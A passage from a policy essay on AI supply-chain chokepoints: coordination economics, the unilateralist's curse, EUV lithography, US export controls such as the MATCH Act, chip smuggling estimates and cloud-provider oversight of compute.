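| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.026 | 38 |

Compute is the most concentrated of these areas and data the least, which fits the general picture of the supply chain. But the shares are based on publicly reported ties, not sales or production. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is counted 48 times because it made the news in all 48 months, while an unannounced order for machines is left out. Even compute, at 0.054, looks like a market with 18 equal competitors, whereas Akimitsu's market-share figures for EUV machines show a monopoly.

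Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. All 15 organisations in the main ranking were among the 36 names the search started with. Starting with them would tend to put them at the top whether or not they are the most important companies in AI, though they may well be.

Counting an organisation's ties is a poor guide to whether it can stop production, because a sole supplier with a few large customers has few ties. ASML appears in none of the published tables of organisations that are best connected, are furthest upstream, or link separate groups of companies. It is not even among the five companies with the most ties in semiconductors. Cen and colleagues mention it as an example of a chip supplier and as an investor in the French developer Mistral. TSMC ranks furthest upstream, although it buys its EUV machines from ASML.

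The map is no better at showing diffuse fragility. Developers copy text from the public web without signing contracts with the people who wrote it, and volunteers who maintain software libraries seldom publicize their work. The figure for data therefore describes companies that license or label data but hardly reflects the material that nearly every developer uses. The map is most useful for tracing announced deals between organizations, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete and densest around the large developers.

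### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. Falcon runs in the innermost part of the Windows operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

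CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that could protect only computers that had not yet installed it. A machine that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so in many cases somebody had to go to it and delete the faulty file by hand.

Until it released the file, CrowdStrike had complete control over a single point of failure. Afterwards, the repair depended on thousands of customers, as it does when a library is compromised. The best time for a safety measure was before release, when CrowdStrike needed no one else's agreement. It could have sent the file to a small group of computers and waited. If it had started with 1% of the machines that failed and noticed the fault there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company introduced staged releases after the incident.

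The cap on operating systems that Geer and colleagues proposed would have helped some organisations more than others. If Windows had failed, an airline that ran it on only half its computers would have kept the other half running. But if the airline used Windows for check-in and another system to schedule crews, its flights would still have stopped, because they need both check-in and crew scheduling.

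CrowdStrike's customers cannot replace their security software overnight, so the company could also serve as a chokepoint until they switched to a competitor.

### Does spreading supply give up control?

The usual remedy for depending on one supplier is to find another. A second supplier appears to make the supply chain more resilient but harder to control, because a government that could close a stage by giving orders to one firm would then have to stop two.

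A factory fire and a refused export licence both stop a machine from reaching its buyer. A second supplier protects the buyer from both, provided it doesn't depend on the first supplier's parts or government. In this case, reducing fragility unavoidably weakens control. China's efforts to make its own AI chips protect its developers from American export controls for the same reason they would protect against an accident at Nvidia.

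Other remedies protect against accidents but leave the supplier able to refuse its customers. A company can release updates in stages, vary the memory layout of each computer or open another factory of its own, and its customers will still have no other supplier. A stock of spare parts partly weakens the power to refuse, because it protects the buyer until the parts run out.

The new supplier's location also matters. From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to prue, the US Department of Defense required at least two plants to be able to make each critical electronic component. If both plants were in the United States, the rule made supplies safer without weakening the government's authority over them. prue recommends a similar policy for AI chips, so that a flaw in Nvidia's products could not disable every government system at once. Buying from AMD as well would help with such a flaw, but TSMC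 makes the processors for both companies. A disaster at its plants would still stop the supply of new chips, and a government with authority over TSMC could still cut off both companies.

Lithography is the clearest example of the choice between a resilient supply chain and a controllable one. A serious fire at Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes ASML's lenses and mirrors, could halt EUV machine production worldwide. An independent Japanese manufacturer would remove that danger, but the Dutch export ban would then work only as long as Japan also refused licences.

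## How many actors have to cooperate

A safety measure's coordination requirement is the smallest set of actors who must all comply for the measure to work. It depends largely on whether the suppliers are complements or substitutes. ASML and Carl Zeiss SMT are complements because an EUV machine needs the work of both, so either company could stop a sale. An independent Japanese EUV manufacturer would be a substitute for ASML, so both would have to refuse to sell to a buyer.

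### Complements and substitutes

Suppose that n suppliers each refuse a buyer with probability r, and that they decide independently. A buyer who needs all of them succeeds only if nobody refuses, which has probability (1 − r)^n. The chance that the buyer goes without is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^n. If any one supplier will do, the buyer goes without only when all of them refuse, which has probability r^n. With r = 0.9, the results are:

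| Number of suppliers | Buyer goes without if it needs all of them | Buyer goes without if any one will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% |

Suppliers of complements can block a product even when each one rarely refuses. If ten suppliers each independently refuse 20% of the time, a buyer who needs all ten fails 89% of the time. If they supplied substitutes, so that the buyer needed only one of them, each would have to refuse about 99% of the time for the buyer to fail as often.

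Most products need several inputs, some from many suppliers and some from few. If each supplier independently refuses with probability r = 0.9, a buyer who needs one input from a sole supplier and another from any of ten fails 93% of the time. Having ten suppliers for the second input hardly helps, because the sole supplier of the first will usually refuse.

The formulas also assume that suppliers decide independently, but firms under the same export law do not. If a government enforces such a law with probability 90% and its ten firms always obey, a buyer who could use any of them fails 90% of the time, compared with 35% if each firm independently refused with probability 90%. When suppliers are substitutes, the number of governments with authority over them therefore matters more than the number of firms.

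The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If a product needs every input, one breakdown can stop production just as one refusal can.

The side that has to succeed everywhere has the harder task. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) gives the example of intelligence agencies and terrorists. A single agency can foil a plot by discovering it, whereas one careless operation can expose the terrorists.

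### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, but people can put more or less effort into maintaining a software library or guarding a secret. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine into a shared result. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied them to computer systems and explained them using a city's defences. With a summation (or total-effort) good, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work. With a weakest-link good, it depends on the wall's lowest point. With a best-shot good, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

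In Varian's model, each person keeps working until the extra safety is no longer worth the extra effort to them. Suppose one family, acting alone, would build a wall six metres high, and another, with less to lose, would build only three. If safety depends on total effort, the first family does all six metres' worth of work and the second does nothing, because the city is already safer than the second family would have made it alone. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, the second family builds its section to three metres and the first does the same, since anything higher would be wasted.

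A newcomer who cares more about safety than anyone else therefore improves a system that depends on total effort, while one who cares less than anyone else weakens a system that depends on its weakest link. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, adding people affects neither system.

The legal remedies differ too. When reliability depends on total effort, Varian would fine whoever can prevent failures most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest link, a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it.

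People are less tempted to free-ride, or leave the work to others, when a system depends on its weakest link, because anyone who shirks also suffers. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

Distrust can still prevent cooperation. Suppose two people can each contribute $1, and each receives $2 only if both do. Contributing is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other person is more than 50% likely to contribute. If ten people must all contribute for each to receive $2, and they decide independently, each needs to believe that each of the others is at least 93% likely to contribute.

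In Hirshleifer's example, each resident of an island called Anarchia builds a section of dyke, and the sea floods everyone over the lowest section. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident could also build a dyke along the inland side of his property. On a square island divided between two people, he would then need a dyke three sides long instead of two. If his neighbour protected her own coast, they would build five sides in total, one more than a shared dyke around the island would need. Cooperation would take less building, but he can stay dry without it. Before concluding that a safety measure needs everyone, it is worth checking whether people can protect themselves and how much effort that would take.

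### Diseases, vaccines and pollution

The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to problems between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread back to other countries from any one where it survives. Ending smallpox took about $100 million in international assistance and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong incentive to eliminate it, since nobody would then need to vaccinate again. The campaign still nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share of the work and rich countries volunteered little money.

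Polio vaccines are a best-shot good. A private American foundation paid for the research, and the whole world uses the results. Reducing greenhouse gases is a summation good, because a tonne of emissions has the same effect wherever it comes from. Most of the large emitters have to cooperate, but not every country does.

Barrett developed the framework in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which treats mutual restraint, or agreement on what states should not do, as a separate topic. Restraint is hard to sustain when each country would rather leave it to the others. States can require their citizens to pay taxes, but there is no world government to require states to join a treaty.

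*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows why adding countries can make matters worse. Suppose each country can reduce its pollution at a cost to itself of 2.5, and each reduction brings every country a benefit of 1. If three countries all reduce their pollution, each gains 0.5. If one dropped out, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too. Each country can foresee this, so all three stay in.

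If ten countries all cooperate, each gains 7.5. A country that drops out gains 9 without contributing. The other nine still gain 6.5 each by continuing, so they have no reason to carry out a threat to stop. In Barrett's model, cooperation can fail among three countries on some problems and hold among 200 on others, but worldwide cooperation lasts only when there is little to gain from it. A compute treaty would face the same difficulty if its members could punish a defector only by abandoning the treaty themselves.

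Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. Nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases limited emissions for only 38 wealthy countries and had no comparable way to deter others from staying out.

Anomaly (2009), a review of Barrett's book in *Book Review*, calls this comparison plausible but incomplete, because the ozone-damaging chemicals had fairly cheap replacements and fossil fuels did not. Treaty design may therefore explain less of the Montreal Protocol's success than it seems to, since a given penalty is more likely to work when compliance is cheap.

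### The unilateralist's curse

Everyone who has a dangerous design must cooperate to keep it secret, because any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a harmful release can be likely even when everyone involved means well.

The model has N actors, any of whom can take a particular step alone. They all want to take it only if it would be good for the world as a whole. Each actor estimates the step's value, with a random error independent of the others' errors, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, and each actor has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

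If each actor independently has a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 40% with ten actors and 64% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Most of the actors judge correctly, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

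Irreversible steps make the problem worse. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859 to provide some hunting and "a touch of home". The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

It can also be hard to know how many people could act. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, independently worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. A count of the people who could release a secret therefore has to include those who could rediscover it. For an open-weight release, that means every developer able to build a comparable model.

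Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can compensate for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two actors do best if each acts only when its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54. For four actors, the threshold rises to 1. The actors don't need to talk to one another, but each needs a rough idea of how many others there are.

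Actors can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety guidelines. Following national law is another way to avoid acting alone, but it is not enough when every country makes its own law, because the government with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

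### Shared mistakes and useful dissent

The 40% figure depends heavily on errors being independent. If ten companies all rely on the same safety test, which wrongly clears a dangerous product 5% of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is 5%, not 40%. But if the test fails, all ten may release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real actors often share information and are unsure how many others there are.

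Agreement is also less reassuring when people share the same information. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which most people take their opinion from a single guru. A majority vote would then reflect only the guru's judgement. If a smaller group of people with different backgrounds all disagreed with the guru, their view might be better evidence.

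The model also gives every actor the same chance of making a mistake. If nine actors would never take the step and the tenth has a 40% chance of doing so, the overall risk is the same 40%. Appeals for restraint to all ten would then accomplish little, but persuading or stopping the tenth could remove the whole risk. A regulator choosing between these approaches has to know something about the individual actors as well as how many there are.

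The essay's main objection is that acting alone has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed publication, so a vote among those officials would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote including people outside the government might have favored publication. They also suspect that people remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones.

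The essay replies that dissenters already face many obstacles, from social pressure to prison, that a general rule of restraint would add another, and that it would be better to argue about specific harms. The added obstacle is a good reason not to apply the rule everywhere, but the problem remains when a mistake would be severe and permanent.

Rules that require unanimity can also block good actions. If ten countries must all ratify a beneficial treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

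Institutions often catch individual mistakes before they do much harm. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist partly to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist’s curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three.

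### Five questions for a safety lever

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, identified three things that affect whether states cooperate with no authority above them: what they stand to gain, how many of them there are, and whether they expect to deal with one another again. The prospect of future dealings helps only if they can tell who has cheated. These points, together with legal authority and the possibility of repair, lead to five questions about any safety lever:

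1. Who must comply? One willing supplier can block a product if the suppliers are complements. If they are substitutes, all of them must refuse, as must anyone who could soon join them.
2. Can anyone bind them? A government with authority over every supplier can replace many separate decisions with one.
3. Can anyone see whether they comply? Penalties do not deter people who expect to cheat unnoticed.
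4. Does defecting pay? If it does, someone has to offer a reward for complying or a large enough penalty for cheating. Oye adds that two rivals may both prefer an arms race to arms control, in which case they have no common interest for an agreement to serve.
5. Can anyone undo a failure? A measure can tolerate occasional violations if someone can reverse them, but a single permanent one may defeat it.

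Suppose every large AI data centre needs a special cooling pump and only three firms make it. Alder and Birch are in Northland, and Cedar is in Southland. Northland wants all three to sell only to data centres that admit safety inspectors.

Any of the three firms' pumps will do, so the rule holds only if all three firms comply. If each firm has an independent 90% chance of complying, the rule has a 73% chance of holding. Northland can pass a law that binds Alder and Birch but has no authority over Cedar. If Southland passed the same law and each government had an independent 90% chance of enforcing its own, the rule would have an 81% chance of holding.

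Southland has not agreed to this. Northland could go ahead alone, but that would only limit the number of pumps that reach uninspected data centres. If the operators of those data centres want 1,000 pumps a year and Cedar can make 200, they will get at most 200 a year until Cedar expands its factory.

Compliance is fairly easy to verify, because the pumps are bulky and customs officers record each shipment. An approved data centre could still resell its pumps, so inspectors would have to check serial numbers occasionally.

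Cedar has good reason to defect even if Southland passes the law. If each forbidden sale brings it $40,000 in extra profit and inspectors catch one in four, the fine would have to exceed $160,000 a pump to make cheating unprofitable.

Some failures would be reversible. If each pump needs a new seal every six months and only its manufacturer can supply one, the manufacturer can disable a wrongly sold pump by withholding the seal. That would no longer work if an engineer published the designs for the pump and its seals, because other factories could then make both.

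Northland's position would be much stronger if the three firms were complements, with Alder making the motor, Birch the seals and Cedar the controller for every pump. It could then block sales through either of its own firms, whatever Southland decided. But a fire at any of the three factories could halt worldwide pump production.

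## Lithography machines and AI chips

An EUV machine needs several parts that each have only one possible supplier, and those suppliers are in different countries, so more than one government could stop a sale. Immersion DUV machines and finished chips are harder to control, because the machines have a second manufacturer and the chips are small enough to smuggle.

### How an EUV machine prints finer lines

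The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers estimate the limit with a formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors collect. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and have an NA of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they can print in a single exposure is about 36 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm.

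Light of such a short wavelength is hard to produce and steer. A powerful laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

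The machine also has to hold its parts in place, often to within less than the width of an atom. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment can spoil the chips.

ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines partly because it had help that its rivals lacked. American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s with money from Intel and other chipmakers, and the US government let ASML join the research but kept Japanese firms out. Nikon built experimental EUV machines but never sold one for production. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML to help pay for development. According to Reuters, ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips from its EUV machines did not appear until 2019.

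### Who can block a sale

Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser, both in Germany. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego, formerly the independent firm Cymer, makes the light source. The Dutch, German and American governments could therefore each stop production.

These vetoes are not equally useful. The Dutch government licenses each export, so it can block a sale to one customer and allow a sale to another. If Germany stopped shipments of mirrors, neither TSMC nor any Chinese buyer would get new machines. To single out China, Germany would have to let Zeiss supply ASML only on condition that ASML not sell the finished machines there. The United States already imposes such conditions through export rules that can cover foreign products containing American parts or technology.

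Accidents and wars disrupt supplies to customers indiscriminately. In January 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory damaged an area that made clamps for EUV machines, but it did not significantly reduce the company's output. Weeks later, Russia's invasion of Ukraine shut down two firms that had supplied about half the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a gas that the lasers in DUV machines need. Chipmakers got by on stockpiles and neon from other countries, but Zeiss's mirrors would have been much harder to replace.

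ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan both make immersion DUV machines, so both countries have to block exports to keep a Chinese factory from buying one.

Japan's consent may matter less than this suggests. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's but that Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. However, those factories could usually buy from ASML, and a Chinese factory with no other choice would have a much stronger reason to make Nikon's machines work.

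### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

The name "7 nm" refers to a generation of chips and doesn't match the size of anything on them. The finest lines on such a chip have a half-pitch of about 15 to 20 nm, too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. A factory can print them by multi-patterning. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has made 7 nm chips this way.

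Every extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. Suppose a chip has ten layers with fine detail, and each exposure has a 1% chance of ruining it. With one exposure per layer, 90% of the chips work. With three per layer, 74% work (0.99^30). Each layer also takes three times as long, so the machine produces 27% as many good chips an hour.

Actual yields, the proportion of chips that work, are secret, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its newest AI chips had risen to nearly 40% from 20% a year earlier. A company that had to make a profit in open competition might give up at such yields, but Huawei has a protected home market and a government that badly wants the chips.

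Gilli and colleagues expect multi-patterning to become less competitive at 5 nm and below, the generations used for the most advanced AI chips. At 7 nm, the ban on EUV machines has made chips scarcer and more expensive but has not stopped China from making them. China's output depends heavily on its immersion machines, and the US and Dutch governments are now in dispute over these.

### The MATCH Act

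In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023, including licence requirements for the more advanced immersion lithography machines. The Dutch government had criticised the American restrictions, and it has since tightened its own several times (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). China can still buy some older immersion models.

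The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones before the United States restricted their companies itself. The act would in effect stop ASML from selling new immersion machines to China. An earlier version would also have banned servicing. After negotiations, companies would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

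The bill's sponsors have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 they arranged to add it to the Senate's version along with two bills on finished chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. Faisal reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 5, Congress had not yet passed the final text, which the negotiators expected to release within days.

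People in both US parties want to deny China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. They have a good practical argument for including allies in the controls, because a ban achieves little if Chinese factories can buy what they need from a Dutch or Japanese company. American equipment makers already face restrictions that ASML does not. SMIC was able to make 7 nm chips with machines that an earlier round of controls left on sale.

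The Dutch government objects largely to the United States making decisions for Dutch companies. Trade minister Sjoerdsma opposes applying American rules to them and says the bill would also hurt chip firms elsewhere in Europe. Stan reports that Sjoerdsma will ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passes it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) adds that he will appeal directly to Congress. His government is also seeking support in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

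China might also retaliate. In 2025, it responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The restrictions hurt European companies too. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML has to stop servicing Chinese customers' machines.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in 2024 that the American campaign had become more economically motivated, which made the national security case for it harder to sustain. Fouquet has an obvious interest in saying so, but American equipment makers would also gain from a rule that put ASML under the same restrictions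 they face.

Immersion machines are a coordinated chokepoint. The MATCH Act is an attempt to close it by threatening Dutch and Japanese companies instead of getting their governments' consent, much as Washington did with SWIFT. The threat is credible because ASML needs its American subsidiary and American customers. But Reiners points out that the White House would have discretion over enforcement, and that Trump has tried to stay on good terms with China's president, Xi Jinping. The United States might therefore not enforce the law even if it passed.

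### The 350 machines already in China

Chinese factories run an estimated 350 ASML immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. @lithos_graphein argues that a ban on servicing them would be a disastrous mistake, because ASML would have to walk away from all of them. Chinese engineers could then take the machines apart and service them without worrying about losing ASML's help. They would also gain access to the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs. Even the factories that run the machines cannot see this data now. China could eventually make its own immersion machines, and Western export controls on them would no longer matter.

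The engineer would rather ASML kept selling China some immersion machines indefinitely. As long as Chinese factories can buy from ASML, they have little reason to put up with a worse domestic machine, so a domestic competitor never gets the customers and experience it needs. This is the opposite of the usual argument, which is that China will soon have its own machines, so the West should stop selling while a ban can still do some good.

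This argument is partly convincing, because servicing gives ASML continuing influence over its machines that a total ban would end. But the 350 machines are already in Chinese factories, and a determined government could take a few out of production now to study them. Losing servicing would also hurt production, perhaps quickly, while reverse engineering would take years. The argument depends on how long the machines would run without ASML and how much a competitor could learn from their data, and there is little public evidence on either.

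The softer rule in the current text would avoid some of the danger, because the US government could allow enough servicing to keep ASML's engineers in the factories, or refuse it in some cases. It would then be deciding each time how much to help factories whose output it wants to limit.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, with help from former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered older machines. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and could produce EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main difficulties was copying the precision of Western optics.

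ASML took 18 years to go from prototype to commercial chips. China should need less time, because its engineers know the method works and some have already worked on it. But the 2030 estimate is for a first working chip, and building a machine that runs day and night with few defects would take much more work after that.

American officials suspected that a complete ASML machine had reached China, but ASML denied it. Such a machine might help the Shenzhen team. Gilli and colleagues think that studying it could speed up work on individual components and reveal some design choices. It would not give Chinese engineers the experience ASML gained through years of trial and error, its relationships with suppliers or its ability to keep the machines running.

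A smuggled EUV machine could be useful even to someone who cannot copy it. In an established factory, one machine can process about 1,500 wafers (silicon discs) a day. If each wafer needs 15 EUV layers and holds 60 large AI processors, that machine could print about two million processors a year, before accounting for defects. Without ASML's engineers and parts, a smuggled machine would produce far fewer, and might not run at all. But keeping one machine working is easier than learning to build more, so successfully smuggling even one would matter.

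Immersion DUV machines are more likely to be copied successfully than EUV machines, because their design is simpler and Chinese engineers would have hundreds of them to experiment on, in factories whose staff already know how to use them. Still, the argument about possession also weakens the engineer's warning about the 350 immersion machines. If studying an EUV machine teaches engineers so little about building one, there should also be limits to what they can learn from older machines.

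### Smuggled chips and changing rules

Finished chips are much harder to track. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips, and a server that holds eight of them fits in a crate. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

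Senators questioned Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Reiners writes that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until the affair broke.

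Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The central figure would be somewhat more than the number of chips in the largest training clusters of the time. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

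Prosecutors find much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the central estimate for 2024. Smuggling still costs buyers money and leaves them without the manufacturer's support, so the controls reduce supply, but they don't reliably keep chips from a buyer who is willing to pay.

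American policy on legal sales has changed repeatedly:

| Date | US policy on AI chip sales to China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs weaker versions that comply |
| October 2023 | Restricts the weaker versions. Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 |
| July to August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again and arranges to take 15% of the revenue |
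| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the more powerful H200 and take 25% |
| December 2026 | Still allows the H200 case by case, while Congress prepares to ban the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months |

The first two changes closed gaps that Nvidia had found. The later ones are harder to explain by a consistent view of which chips are dangerous, since the US government first restricted the H20 and eight months later allowed a much more powerful chip. They also weaken the US position with allies. The Dutch government can reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling older machines to China when the United States was willing to take a share of Nvidia's sales there.

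China has also been discouraging purchases. In 2025 its officials questioned the H20's security and told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Faisal writes that Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter.

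Beijing apparently hopes that Chinese companies will rely on Huawei instead of Nvidia. An American ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips would help by removing a competitor that Chinese developers might prefer. It would also make lithography more important, because Huawei needs factories that can print its designs.

The other two bills address some of the gaps. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales and also cover Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States.

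### Whom the controls restrain

The controls on machines and chips do not limit what an American company may train at home. An American developer can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford even if its safety practices are careless, while a careful Chinese developer cannot legally buy chips that require a licence if it has been unable to get one. The three bills distinguish between buyers by country rather than by how safely they develop AI.

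Export controls could still reduce the risk. If fewer developers can build a frontier model, fewer have to agree on any limit, and fewer might release a dangerous model by mistake. But so far the controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them from building frontier models. Chinese organisations released nearly half of the frontier models of 2025, often with open weights, so the number of actors whose restraint matters has not fallen much.

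The controls also provide extra time, which makes AI safer only if somebody uses it well. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and export controls extend their lead to a year. They could spend the extra six months testing their next model and still release it first. If they release it on the original date instead, the controls will have delayed the Chinese equivalent without reducing the risks of the American model. None of the three bills requires developers to spend the time on safety.

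The controls' effect on the chances of an agreement with China is less clear. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres, which would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. But Beijing has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it might see such an offer as another way to hold China back. Relaxing the controls would also matter less to China as it makes more of its own chips.

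Allies' reasons for cooperating matter too. Reiners writes that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI, partly because Chinese competition gives Europe an alternative to closed American models. They might find it easier to support a rule that applied to everyone. For example, the Netherlands could license EUV machines only to factories that report who buys their AI chips, whether the buyers are American, Chinese or European.

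The Netherlands could start such a scheme without China's agreement, but it would need America's. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to report on American customers, and Washington could block the scheme by withholding the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego.

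## Cloud providers

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them. A manufacturer has little control over a chip after selling it, but a rented chip stays in the cloud provider's building, where the provider can measure its use and switch it off. Cloud computing therefore looks like a promising place for a safety rule, although customers can choose among many providers and some of the largest AI developers do not need one.

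### What a provider can see and do

Cloud firms already keep most of the records a safety rule would need, because they use them for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts these records by what they reveal and how easily a customer could falsify them. Customers can fake names, addresses and payment details fairly easily, but it is almost impossible to fake billing records, which show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Providers also measure power use and traffic between machines, and some log how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow its program. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

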